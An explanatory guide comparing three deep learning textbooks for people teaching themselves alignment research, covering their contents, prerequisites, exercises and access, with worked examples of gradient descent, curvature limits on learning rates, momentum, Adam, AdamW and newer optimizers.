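# Deep learning textbooks for people teaching themselves AI alignment research

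## The three books: aims, contents, prerequisites and exercises

Deep learning is machine learning with deep neural networks, which are large, layered mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from being fitted to data. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The most capable AI systems are deep neural networks, so alignment research relies heavily on deep learning, and people teaching themselves alignment research often begin with a general deep learning textbook. Three such books have become standard. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) is the oldest. *Understanding Deep Learning* (Prince, 2023) covers the same topics for a later generation of networks. *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (Bishop and Bishop), published a month before Prince's book, centres on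 probability theory.

Much technical alignment work consists of experiments on neural networks. A researcher might record the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a sentence, then train a small second model to predict from them whether the sentence is true. If that works, the next step is to change the numbers and see whether the network's output changes. Another researcher might train a model further on human ratings of its answers and check whether the improvement holds up on questions unlike the rated ones. A third might deliberately plant a flaw in a model to test whether colleagues' detection methods catch it. All three have to choose a quantity for training to minimize, run the training, hold back data for testing, and understand the network's equations well enough to know what to measure. A general textbook teaches those skills, or at least the ideas behind them.

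Prince comes close to giving a reason for alignment research in his first chapter. He writes that people do not usually know how a deep network reaches a decision or what information it uses, and that it is unknown whether anyone can build complex systems that are fully transparent even to their creators. He also warns that, at worst, people could neither control a system more capable than humans nor work out its goals. Bishop and Bishop (2025), in the preface to *Глубокое обучение*, the licensed Russian translation of their book, explain that they left out ethical and social questions because a technical textbook cannot do them justice. They add that any serious discussion of those questions needs a sound knowledge of how the technology works, which is roughly what self-learners want from the book.

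### The basic ideas, on a straight line

Prince introduces most of the necessary vocabulary with the simplest model available, a straight line that predicts an output y from an input x:

y = φ₀ + φ₁x

The model's *parameters* are φ₀, where the line crosses the vertical axis, and φ₁, the line's slope. Each choice of parameters gives a different line, so the equation describes a family of lines. Training means searching this family for the line that best matches a set of known input and output pairs, the *training data*.

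The search needs a score. The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training tries to make it small. For a line, the usual choice is to take the gap between prediction and truth for every training example, square it, and add up the results:

L = Σᵢ (φ₀ + φ₁xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Squaring the errors penalizes a line equally for passing above or below a point by the same distance. Prince plots twelve examples with three candidate lines, whose losses are 10.28, 7.07 and 0.20. The third has the lowest loss of any possible line on those points.

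A smaller case can be worked by hand. Take three training examples, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and start from the line y = x, so that φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ = 1. The predictions are 1, 2 and 3, the errors are −1, −1 and −2, and the loss is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The *gradient* is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Differentiating the formula for L gives

∂L/∂φ₀ = 2 Σᵢ (φ₀ + φ₁xᵢ − yᵢ) = 2 × (−4) = −8

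∂L/∂φ₁ = 2 Σᵢ xᵢ(φ₀ + φ₁xᵢ − yᵢ) = 2 × (−9) = −18

Both numbers are negative, so raising either parameter a little lowers the loss. *Gradient descent* takes a small step against the gradient, here one hundredth of the gradient's length, which moves φ₀ to 0.08 and φ₁ to 1.18. The loss drops from 6 to about 2.77. Repeating the step many times brings the line close to y = 0.33 + 1.5x, the best fit to these three points, with a loss of about 0.17.

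A model can have a low training loss and still do badly on new examples, so researchers keep some examples out of training as *test data*. If the test example is (4, 6), the fitted line predicts 6.33, for a squared error of 0.11, about twice the average squared error on the training points. A model's *generalization* is how well it does on examples it did not train on. One test point is far too few to measure this, but the procedure is the same with a million.

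A neural network replaces the line with a chain of steps called *layers*. A layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer does the same with the results. The weights are parameters, just as φ₀ and φ₁ were. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to one linear layer.

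A *language model* is usually a network of this kind that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is 1.39 if the probability was 0.25, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. GPT-3, the language model Prince uses as a worked example in his chapter on transformers, has 175 billion parameters but is still trained by computing a gradient and taking a step.

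### What the books contain and for whom

Goodfellow and colleagues published *Deep Learning* with MIT Press in November 2016, before the 2017 introduction of the transformer, the network design on which most language models are based. The bookseller Porchlight Books lists the book at 800 pages and describes its readers as students planning careers in industry or research, and software engineers who want to start using deep learning in their products. Goodfellow and colleagues describe them more simply as students and practitioners entering the field.

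Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's *Deep Learning* has 20 chapters, made up of an introduction and three parts. Chapters 2 to 5 cover linear algebra, probability and information theory, numerical computation and the basics of machine learning. Chapters 6 to 12 cover practice that was established when the book was published, including feedforward networks (plain stacks of layers), regularization (methods for improving results on new data), optimization, convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks (which read a sequence one element at a time), practical methodology and applications. The last eight chapters cover research topics, from linear factor models and autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their own input) through Monte Carlo methods (which estimate quantities by random sampling) to deep generative models (which learn to produce new examples).

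This third part was partly a forecast of where the field would go, and is best read as one in 2026. The first two parts have dated less, because their mathematics is long established and most of the training methods are still in use.

Prince calls his book the "spiritual successor" to Goodfellow's, which he considers a fantastic resource that lacks recent advances. MIT Press released Prince's book on 5 December 2023, and Porchlight Books lists *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) at 544 pages. Prince says it has no proofs and almost no code. He wants readers to understand the ideas well enough to apply deep learning where no recipe exists yet, as in a research project. In an interview with RBC Borealis, the bank-owned research institute where he had been a research director, he said he had also written for economists, biologists, climate scientists and others outside machine learning.

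His 21 chapters follow the order in which a newcomer would need them:

- Chapters 2 to 9 take supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) from the straight line to deep networks, loss functions, training, measurement and regularization.
- Chapters 10 to 13 present convolutional networks, residual networks, transformers and networks for graphs.
- Chapters 14 to 18 are about learning without labelled answers, with a chapter each on four kinds of generative model.
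- Chapter 19 introduces reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Prince himself calls the treatment superficial and says the topic deserves its own book.
- Chapter 20 asks why deep learning works at all, and chapter 21 is about ethics.

The last two chapters of *Understanding Deep Learning* have no close counterpart in the other books. Prince admits that the title is partly a joke, because nobody really understands deep learning. Chapter 20 covers the open questions of why such large networks are easy to train, why they generalize, and whether they need to be so large or so deep. Prince brought in the philosopher Travis LaCroix, who did most of the work on the ethics chapter. He told RBC Borealis that the subject had intimidated him and that he mainly helped make the text accessible to engineers.

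Springer published Bishop and Bishop's book at the start of November 2023 and lists it at 649 pages plus preliminaries. Springer says the book is for both newcomers and experienced practitioners, and suits a two-semester undergraduate or postgraduate course and self-study equally well. Chris Bishop had already written two well-known textbooks, one on neural networks in 1995 and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* in 2006. Bishop and Bishop describe the new book as a successor to the first and a companion to the second. They reworked material from the 2006 book but dropped nearly all of its Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the possible values of a model's parameters. They also chose not to survey the latest research, because they expected the core ideas to last longer.

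The 20 chapters cover what they consider the core material. The first chapter describes the history and impact of deep learning, the next two cover probability, and two more cover single-layer networks for regression and classification. Chapter 6 introduces deep networks, and the chapters after it cover gradient descent, backpropagation (the method for computing gradients through many layers), regularization and convolutional networks. Chapter 11 returns to probability with graphical models, diagrams that show which variables depend directly on which. The book then covers transformers and graph networks, followed by seven chapters on sampling, hidden variables and generative models. Six chapters are mainly about probability and statistical models, and they fill about 220 of the roughly 600 pages of main text. Prince covers some probability in a 14-page appendix and introduces the rest as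 he needs it.

Prince reaches neural networks much sooner than Bishop and Bishop, which makes the first month of study very different. In Prince, the first neural network appears on page 25 and the chapter on transformers starts on page 207. Bishop and Bishop start their chapter on deep networks on page 171 and the one on transformers on page 357. Prince told RBC Borealis that he introduces neural networks after only eight pages of technical discussion, where other books can take hundreds. He also said he left out recurrent networks because transformers seemed to be replacing them, and energy-based models because they require too much extra mathematics. A self-learner who is impatient to reach language models will find Prince's order less frustrating, but a reader who has worked through Bishop and Bishop's early chapters already knows the probability needed for generative models.

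Prince thanks Christopher Bishop in his acknowledgements, and Bishop and Bishop list the books by Prince and Goodfellow among those closest to their own in level and style.

### Mathematics, exercises and access

All three books require calculus, linear algebra and probability, but they differ in how much of each a reader must already know. Goodfellow and colleagues review the mathematics in their opening chapters, at a pace that suits readers who have studied it before. Prince says that any second-year undergraduate in a quantitative subject should manage the chapters up to graph networks, and that the chapters on generative models and reinforcement learning require more probability and calculus. Bishop and Bishop teach probability from the beginning and summarize useful results from linear algebra in an appendix, but they expect readers to know multivariate calculus, meaning derivatives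 of functions with several inputs, like the two computed above for the line.

| | Goodfellow and colleagues | Prince | Bishop and Bishop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics assumed | Calculus, linear algebra, probability; some programming | Introductory calculus, linear algebra and probability; more for the later chapters | Multivariate calculus; some linear algebra |
| Mathematics reviewed | Chapters 2 to 4 | Appendices on mathematics and probability; a background notebook | Chapters 2 and 3; appendices on linear algebra, calculus of variations and Lagrange multipliers |
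| Exercises | None in the printed book | Problems in most chapters | Chapters 2 to 20, in graded levels of difficulty |
| Published solutions | None | Starred problems only, on the website | Version 1.0 of the manual covers chapters 2 to 10 |
| Notebooks | None | Python notebooks, with pointers in the margins | None with the book; pseudocode in the text |
| Free access | Web pages, no PDF | PDF under a Creative Commons licence | Full text in a browser reader |
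| Corrections since publication | Small ones only | PDF dated August 2024; repository changed in April 2026 | No new English edition found |

For self-learners, the rows on exercises and solutions probably matter most. Goodfellow and colleagues invite readers to suggest exercises for their website, but the book has no problem sets, so self-learners have to find practice elsewhere. Both newer books have plenty of exercises. Prince uses an asterisk to mark problems whose answers are on his website, while Bishop and Bishop use stars to show difficulty, from one for a few minutes' work to three for something much harder. Readers who use both books can easily confuse the two systems.

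The early problems in Bishop and Bishop give a fair idea of the range of exercises. One uses four dice: yellow has 3 on every face, blue has four 4s and two 0s, green has three 5s and three 1s, and red has two 6s and four 2s. Blue beats yellow, green beats blue, red beats green, and yellow beats red, each with probability 2/3, so no die is best. The solution needs only the rules for adding and multiplying probabilities. A few problems later, the reader must prove that the total area under a Gaussian curve equals one. The solution squares the integral, changes to polar coordinates, and works out how the change of variables rescales the area. Getting stuck there can show readers, before they reach the chapters on networks, that their calculus may need work.

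According to the preface, the book's website provides solutions to every exercise. However, the solutions manual printed with the Russian translation is version 1.0, which stops at chapter 10 and still has question marks in place of some cross-references. It has no solutions to the exercises on transformers or any of the generative models, so self-learners will need a later version for those chapters.

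*Understanding Deep Learning* is the only one of the three books with a full set of notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code a reader can run and change. The notebooks make up for the near absence of code in the text. Prince still updates them, and his *Understanding Deep Learning* repository (2026) has a February 2026 release covering chapters 1 to 21 and further changes from April. The notebooks are an advantage for alignment research because almost every experiment in the field ends up as code.

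All three books can be read for free, so cost need not decide the choice, but the terms of access differ. Prince offers his book as a PDF under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share it non-commercially, with credit and without alterations. Goodfellow and colleagues keep their complete text online, but their contract with MIT Press forbids formats that are easy to copy. They describe the web format as a weak form of copy protection and recommend printing from the Chrome browser. For Bishop and Bishop, the University of Cambridge's *Signal Processing and Pattern Classification* library list links to the full text in an in-browser reader, which it warns may not be convenient. Prince's book is the easiest to read offline and search.

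As of December 2026, none of the three books appears to have a second English edition. Goodfellow and colleagues regard their book as complete and make only small corrections. Prince has corrected his PDF since publication, and in 2023 he told RBC Borealis that he plans a second edition, which could include topics he left out of the first. Springer still lists the first edition of Bishop and Bishop, in which readers have noticed scattered typos. The title page of the 2025 Russian book has the words "second edition", but they refer to the translation, to which the publisher added the solutions.

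### What reviewers and teachers make of them

insideHPC's *Book Review* (2016) predicted that Goodfellow's book would become the "AI-bible" and said that all data scientists and machine learning practitioners should have to read it. This trade review appeared the month after publication, when the book had little competition, so it is better evidence of the book's reputation in 2016 than of its usefulness to a beginner now. Readers without much mathematics find the book difficult. It also lacks exercises and examples in common software, which makes it awkward as a main undergraduate text, though it may still be useful as a reference with a long bibliography.

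Skycak, who taught himself machine learning, reviews Prince's book in *The Best Neural Nets Textbook That I've Seen So Far*. He says he has no connection with the book and believes it would have changed his studies had it existed then. He finds it serious yet friendly, and praises the pictures, the small numerical examples and the references to current work. But he recommends it to people who already know the foundational mathematics and classical machine learning, and he puts it in the third stage of his own four-stage study plan, after both subjects.

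This differs slightly from the publisher's description, reproduced by Porchlight Books, which advertises "minimal mathematical prerequisites". UW-Madison Nexus' *Understanding Deep Learning*, a resource page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists linear algebra, calculus and probability as prerequisites, and recommends PyTorch, a widely used programming library, for following the notebooks. Prince's account reconciles the two fairly well, since he describes the demands as modest for the first thirteen chapters and higher after that. Someone who last studied calculus at school should still plan on some weeks of mathematics first.

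The most prominent praise for Bishop's book is on the page of its publisher, Springer, which chooses endorsements that help sell it. They come from Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the founders of modern deep learning. Hinton admires Chris Bishop's skill at presenting complicated ideas simply, and LeCun says the field badly needed a modern textbook. Bengio's endorsement is the most informative, partly because he co-wrote the rival 2016 book. He singles out the "solid anchoring in probability" of Bishop's book, and the chapter plan supports this.

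Teachers who have to choose among the books are perhaps better judges of them than endorsers. *Online educational resources about deep learning*, a page for students at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, calls Prince "very readable" and suggests that Bishop and Bishop might be the best current option for supplementing the course. But that suggestion is for a companion to lectures, and self-learners have no one else to set the pace or explain the hard parts.

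One university course of 24 lectures uses all three books. Prince is the main assigned reading, and most lectures follow one or more of his chapters. Bishop and Bishop is the supplement, for rigour and for curious readers, and Goodfellow comes last, as a classic for the bibliography. But an optional opening module on probability uses Bishop and Bishop's early chapters, and so do the lectures on detecting objects in images and on recurrent networks, which Prince chose to omit. For lab work, students use a fourth book, *Dive into Deep Learning*, which is built around runnable code.

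The course stops relying on the three textbooks for its lectures on large language models, alignment and fine-tuning, and interpretability. For these it assigns research papers, software courses and material from AI companies, including a reading on how to train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

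## Learning optimization from each book

All three books teach optimization, the search for parameters with a low loss, by starting with gradient descent and then presenting a series of improvements on it. Few alignment researchers design new optimizers, but most train or fine-tune models, and they can mistake the effect of a bad setting for a real finding. For example, a model may fail to learn a flaw that a researcher tried to train into it only because the learning rate was ten times too small.

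A loss with only two parameters is enough to show most of the difficulties:

L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

Here x and y are parameters, and the loss is lowest at x = 0, y = 0. The loss forms a long valley, very steep in the x direction and nearly flat in the y direction.

### How curvature limits the learning rate

The gradient of this loss is (100x, y). Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a *learning rate* α, so each step multiplies x by (1 − 100α) and y by (1 − α).

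For x to shrink, 1 − 100α must lie between −1 and 1, so α must be below 0.02. At exactly 0.02, x jumps back and forth across the valley forever. At 0.021, it grows by 10% a step and after 50 steps is about 117 times its starting size. At 0.019, training is stable, and x falls to a hundredth of its starting value in 44 steps. But each step multiplies y by 0.981, so y needs about 240 steps to fall as far. The best possible fixed rate, roughly 0.0198, saves only ten of those steps.

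The numbers 100 and 1 are second derivatives, which measure *curvature*, or how quickly the slope changes. A network with many parameters has a table of second derivatives called the *Hessian matrix*, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. If the largest eigenvalue is λmax, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss is stable only at learning rates below 2/λmax. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the *condition number*, which is 100 here. When it is large, the loss is *ill-conditioned*, and training is slow because the steep directions require small steps, which take a long time to cross the flat directions.

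Bishop and Bishop derive this limit most directly. Early in chapter 7 they approximate the loss near a minimum by a quadratic bowl, and later they follow each direction of the bowl separately, as above. A reader's blog post on the chapter, *Error Function and Effective Learning Rate*, covers the same argument but has minus signs where the Taylor expansion should have plus signs, so the book is safer to work from.

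Goodfellow and colleagues take a route that also works far from a minimum. In *Numerical Computation*, chapter 4 of their book, they estimate how much one step changes the loss:

change ≈ −α gᵀg + ½α² gᵀHg

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. The first term is the improvement that the slope promises, and the second is the correction for curvature. Starting from (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.021, the slope promises a drop of 210 but curvature adds 220.5, so the loss rises by about 10.5. The same formula gives the best single step, gᵀg / gᵀHg, which is 0.01 here. In *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, their chapter 8, Goodfellow and colleagues turn the two terms into a diagnostic that researchers can track during training. Software can compute gᵀHg without building the full Hessian, so the test is practical even for fairly large networks.

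Prince explains optimization mostly with pictures. One figure in chapter 6 shows gradient descent moving slowly along a valley at a low learning rate and overshooting the valley's sides at a higher one. He explains the Hessian in the notes at the end of the chapter and sets an exercise on it, but he does not derive the limit on the learning rate. A reader who has only Prince will recognize instability but won't be able to predict the learning rate at which it starts.

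One remedy is to reshape the valley. Substituting u = 10x turns the loss into ½(u² + y²), a round bowl, and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the bottom in one step. Rescaling input data before training uses the same idea. Bishop and Bishop cover data normalization in the same chapter as gradient descent, along with batch and layer normalization, which rescale the values inside a network. *Newton's method* reshapes the valley automatically by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, and it also solves the example in one step. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

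### Local minima and saddle points

The example has only one low point, but a network's loss can have many *local minima*, where every small change raises the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. It can also have *saddle points*, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

Prince introduces gradient descent and *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) in chapter 6 with a wave-shaped, two-parameter model whose loss has several local minima. Gradient descent ends up in whichever minimum lies downhill from its start. SGD computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise can move it out of a poor minimum. Small batches also save computation. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that using 10,000 examples instead of 100 takes a hundred times as much computation but makes the gradient estimate only ten times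 as accurate.

The wave-shaped model gives a misleading picture of large networks, and Prince corrects it in chapter 20. He trained four networks of one to four layers, each with about 15,000 parameters, on 4,000 small synthetic examples with random labels. He used the full dataset at every step, which removed the noise, and a small fixed learning rate of 0.0025. All four networks still reached zero training error. Prince takes this as a sign that such losses may have no local minima, but the experiment shows only that these runs did not get stuck, in networks with almost four parameters per example.

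Goodfellow and colleagues give an intuition for why gradient descent might rarely get stuck in a local minimum. At a local minimum, the loss has to curve upwards in every direction. If a coin toss decided whether the loss curved up or down in each direction, a point with zero gradient would be a minimum with probability one half in one dimension, but only about one in a million in twenty dimensions. Almost all such points would be saddle points, and in practice gradient descent often escapes from those. Real curvatures are not independent of each other, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues leave open how common bad minima are in networks of practical size.

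*Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, also includes a test that is still useful. Many practitioners blame local minima whenever training stalls, so the book suggests plotting the size of the gradient over time. If it does not shrink to almost nothing, the network is not at a local minimum or a saddle point, and something else is causing the problem. In one of the book's examples, the gradient grew throughout a successful training run.

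Prince's chapter 20 covers the later evidence, including experiments that found paths of low loss between separately trained solutions. He warns that most of this evidence comes from fully connected and convolutional networks, and that researchers understand transformer losses less well. Since most alignment work now involves transformers, the chapter is a better source of hypotheses than of settled facts.

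### Backpropagation for people who have to debug it

Prince has the best explanation of backpropagation for someone who has to debug code. In chapter 7 he starts with a model that nests a sine, an exponential and a cosine, and has eight scalar parameters. The full derivative for one early parameter takes up three lines and repeats the same exponential three times.

Backpropagation avoids the repetition in two passes. The forward pass computes the model step by step and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass starts from the loss and works towards the input, multiplying by one simple derivative at each step and reusing the result for everything earlier. Prince then repeats the derivation for a network with vectors and matrices, where the rule for a layer's weights Ω is

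∂ℓ/∂Ω = (∂ℓ/∂f) hᵀ

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, h is the list of values that enter the layer, and f is the list the layer computes from them. The formula is useful in debugging. If a weight's gradient is zero, either the value entering the weight was zero or the gradient of the loss with respect to the output that the weight feeds into was zero, and the programmer can print both to see which.

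Goodfellow and colleagues explain backpropagation in section 6.5 using *computational graphs*, diagrams in which nodes are variables and connections are operations. Course slides from Northeastern University (2023) refer students to that section and work through a single neuron with a squared error. The derivative for the neuron's weight is the derivative for its bias multiplied by the input, so computing them separately would repeat most of the work.

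Graphs are most helpful when a value affects the loss through more than one path. Suppose a program computes the example's x² as x times x. Each factor contributes 50x to the derivative, for a total of 100x. Code that follows only one path returns 50x, and the bug is easy to miss because training still works, only more slowly. Prince covers branching only briefly in the text but includes a good exercise on it.

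Bishop and Bishop's chapter 8 has a section on the technique that catches this kind of mistake, numerical differentiation. The programmer nudges a parameter up and down by a small amount and measures how the loss changes:

(L(1.001, 1) − L(0.999, 1)) / 0.002 = 100

A program that reports 50 at this point is wrong. The method needs two evaluations for every parameter, so it is far too slow for training but ideal for checking a handful of parameters. The chapter also covers automatic differentiation, which libraries such as PyTorch use, at greater length than Prince, who leaves the comparison of forward and reverse mode to an exercise. The chapter explains that forward mode needs a pass for each parameter, while reverse mode gets all the derivatives of a single loss from one backward pass.

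Prince's chapter ends with a complete PyTorch program, in which the single line `loss.backward()` performs all of backpropagation. Another line clears the old gradients before each step. Leaving it out is a common bug, because PyTorch adds new gradients to old ones by default. In the August 2024 PDF, the starting learning rate is 0.01 in the text but 0.1 in the code.

The same chapter has the fullest derivation of how to choose starting weights. Prince shows that a layer with D inputs and ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, multiplies the variance of the signal by ½Dσ², where σ² is the variance of the random weights. To keep the signal's variance constant, σ² should be 2/D, a rule called *He initialization*. With 100 inputs, σ² should be 0.02. If it is 0.01 instead, the signal's variance halves at every layer and shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. Goodfellow and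 colleagues state a similar formula without the full derivation, but they also suggest a practical check, which is to run one batch through the untrained network and look for the first layer where the values become too small.

### Momentum and Adam

*Momentum* speeds up the flat direction by letting steps build on one another. In the form that Goodfellow and colleagues use, with the symbols changed to match the example, the update keeps a velocity v:

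v ← βv − αg

φ ← φ + v

where φ stands for the parameters and β is usually about 0.9. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow until they are 1/(1 − β) times their original length, or ten times for β = 0.9. If it keeps changing sign, as it does across the steep direction of the valley, successive contributions partly cancel. With a learning rate of 0.019 and β = 0.9, both x and y fall to a hundredth of their starting values in about 90 steps, where plain gradient descent needed 240.

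Prince multiplies each new gradient by (1 − β), so his velocity is an average of past gradients rather than a sum. With the same settings, his version takes about 200 steps on the example, because each gradient counts for a tenth as much. PyTorch's SGD uses the first form by default, so a learning rate that suits Prince's equation is ten times too large for his own PyTorch code. The symbols are also confusing, because Goodfellow's chapter uses α for the momentum setting and ε for the learning rate, while Prince's uses α for the learning rate and ε for a small constant.

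Goodfellow and colleagues explain momentum best. They compare the parameters to a hockey puck sliding over a surface and show why the puck needs drag proportional to its speed to come to rest at the bottom. Prince gives the update and asks the reader to prove, as an exercise, that it is a weighted sum of all past gradients.

*Adam* gives every parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v, which has nothing to do with the velocity above. Starting from m = v = 0, step t consists of

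m ← βm + (1 − β)g

v ← γv + (1 − γ)g²

m̂ = m / (1 − βᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − γᵗ)

φ ← φ − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Goodfellow and colleagues list the usual defaults: α = 0.001, β = 0.9, γ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

At (1, 1) the gradient of the example is (100, 1). After one step m is (10, 0.1) and v is (10, 0.001). The third and fourth lines, the *bias correction*, divide m by 0.1 and v by 0.001 to give m̂ = (100, 1) and v̂ = (10,000, 1). Dividing m̂ by the square root of v̂ gives almost exactly 1 in both directions, so x and y both move by 0.001. The first step of plain gradient descent would have been a hundred times longer in x than in y.

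The bias correction matters because both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Without it, the first step would be about three times too large, because the square root of v is further below its proper value than m is.

Steps of equal length can still make slow progress. At the default learning rate, Adam needs at least 990 steps to bring y from 1 to 0.01, far more than well-tuned gradient descent. Adam also scales each parameter separately, which helps only if the steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues mention this assumption in passing. If the valley is turned by 45 degrees, both parameters have the same curvature, 50.5, and Adam cannot scale the steep and flat directions differently.

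Of the three books, Prince's explains Adam most clearly. He first divides the gradient by its own size, shows that the result bounces around the minimum without settling, and then adds the averages that fix this. Goodfellow and colleagues list Adam after its predecessors AdaGrad and RMSProp, which helps readers who meet those names in older papers.

### AdamW and warm-up

Researchers often add a penalty to the loss that keeps parameters small, usually (λ/2) times the sum of their squares, where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every parameter by the same fraction at each step, so it is called *weight decay*. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient, so parameters with large gradients shrink less. With λ = 0.1, the penalty at (1, 1) adds 0.1 to both gradients. After the division, it contributes about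 0.001α to the step in x and 0.09α to the step in y, so x, which has the large gradient, hardly decays.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2019), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take the penalty out of the gradient and apply it directly:

φ ← φ − α (m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λφ)

Now both parameters shrink by the fraction αλ. This is *AdamW*, which became the usual choice for training language models.

*Warm-up* means starting with a very small learning rate and raising it over the first few hundred or thousand steps. Adam benefits from warm-up because its first step has the full length α whatever the size of the gradient, so a gradient that is mostly noise from one unrepresentative batch moves the parameters as far as a reliable one would.

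Only Prince covers both AdamW and learning-rate warm-up, and he does so in the notes at the end of chapter 6, where they are easy to miss. In the main text he writes that Adam does not need complex learning-rate schedules. However, large language models are usually trained with a warm-up followed by a long decay. Goodfellow and colleagues published before AdamW existed, and their advice on schedules covers only lowering the rate, typically to about 1% of its starting value. Bishop and Bishop have sections on schedules, Adam and weight decay, but AdamW and warm-up do not appear in any section heading.

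### The edge of stability

In the example the curvature is always 100, so any learning rate above 0.02 diverges. A network's curvature changes during training, so a learning rate that starts below the limit may not stay below it. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur, Li and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent at fixed learning rates and measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian during training. It usually rose until it reached 2/α and then stayed just above that value. From then on the loss went up and down from step to step, but it kept falling over longer periods.

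With a learning rate of 0.02, the largest curvature would settle near 100, the same number as in the example. In these experiments, though, the learning rate determined the final curvature, rather than the curvature determining which learning rates are safe. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run, the curvature started to rise again towards the new, higher limit.

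A small change to the example shows how training can recover after crossing the limit. Suppose the fixed 100 becomes a third parameter s, so that the loss is ½(sx² + y²), and training starts from s = 105 and x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.02. Because s is above 100, x swings more and more widely, reaching about 7.5 after 27 steps, and the loss rises. The gradient for s is ½x², so wider swings push s down faster. Once s drops below 100, the swings shrink, and s ends up at about 94. Something like this also lowers the curvature in real networks, but their curvature tends to grow as well, which doesn't happen in this example.

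None of the three books explains this behaviour. Goodfellow and colleagues came close in 2016, when they noted that the curvature term gᵀHg often grows more than tenfold during training and forces the learning rate down. Prince's chapter 20 was written after the 2021 experiments, but its section on curvature describes the loss surface and doesn't cover how the learning rate shapes the path across it. The 2/λmax rule in Bishop and Bishop is exact for quadratic bowls but only a local guide for networks.

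The original experiments used the full dataset at every step, and small random batches make the pattern less clean. For Adam, Cohen and colleagues reported in a follow-up, *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), that with β = 0.9 and large batches, the curvature measured after Adam's rescaling settles near 38/α. Prince's form of momentum also has a limit of 38/α, so on the example it becomes unstable at a learning rate of 38/100, or 0.38.

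### Which optimizer to use

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there was no consensus on the best optimizer, and that the choice depended largely on which one the user knew how to tune. Prince describes a later dispute in his notes. One group found that SGD with momentum generalized better than Adam, and another found that the difference disappeared after careful tuning of Adam's settings. Prince sides with the second group, partly because SGD is a special case of Adam. He is right that it is a special case, but the settings he gives, β = 0 and γ = 1, do not work in his own formulas because they make 1 − γᵗ zero. Adam turns into SGD when β is zero and ε is very large, if the learning rate grows in proportion to ε.

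The main recent alternative to AdamW is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Any matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions, each with its own strength, and Muon adjusts the momentum matrix until all the strengths are roughly equal. If they were 100 and 1, both would become about 1. Adam does something similar for individual parameters, but Muon's directions come from the matrix itself, so it can work in some of the tilted valleys where Adam fails.

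In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods are really faster. They compared ten optimizers on language models of four sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the training data that scaling research recommends for each size. They tuned every optimizer separately and compared the models at the end of training. Muon and another matrix-based method, Soap, were among the fastest. Their speedup over AdamW was about 1.4 times for the smallest models but only 1.1 times for the largest. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times.

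Much of the gap came from weak baselines. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small model and doubled the training speed just by choosing a better learning rate. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, as the learning rate decayed, so early comparisons were unreliable. Their largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. AdamW with a properly tuned learning rate is still a sensible default for a self-learner fine-tuning small models, and an hour of tuning will probably help more than a new optimizer.

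### What to read, and a check to run

Prince's chapters 6 and 7 should come first, including the notes to chapter 6 and the notebooks. Bishop and Bishop's sections 7.1 to 7.3 then cover the mathematics of the learning-rate limit, and their chapter 8 adds numerical checks and automatic differentiation. Goodfellow's sections 4.3 and 8.2 are still worth reading for their diagnostics, and section 8.3 for momentum. Prince's sections 20.2 and 20.3 make more sense after all of these, and the 2021 paper by Cohen and colleagues should come last.

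The example makes a good first test of whether the reading has sunk in. A learner can code it in PyTorch, start at (1, 1), and compare the results with these numbers:

- Plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.019 should bring y to about 0.01 after 240 steps.
- At 0.021, x should be about 117 after 50 steps.
- With momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.019, both parameters should stay below 0.01 in size after about 90 steps. If y takes about 200, the code is using Prince's form of momentum.
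- Adam at its default settings should move both parameters from 1 to 0.999 on the first step.

The learner can next try a real network, such as the small one that Prince's notebook trains with full-batch gradient descent. A few added lines can estimate the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian every hundred steps by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian and rescaling it. The learner can then plot these estimates against 2/α. At the notebook's learning rate of 0.0025 the limit is 800, which the curvature may never reach, so repeating the run at several higher rates is worthwhile.

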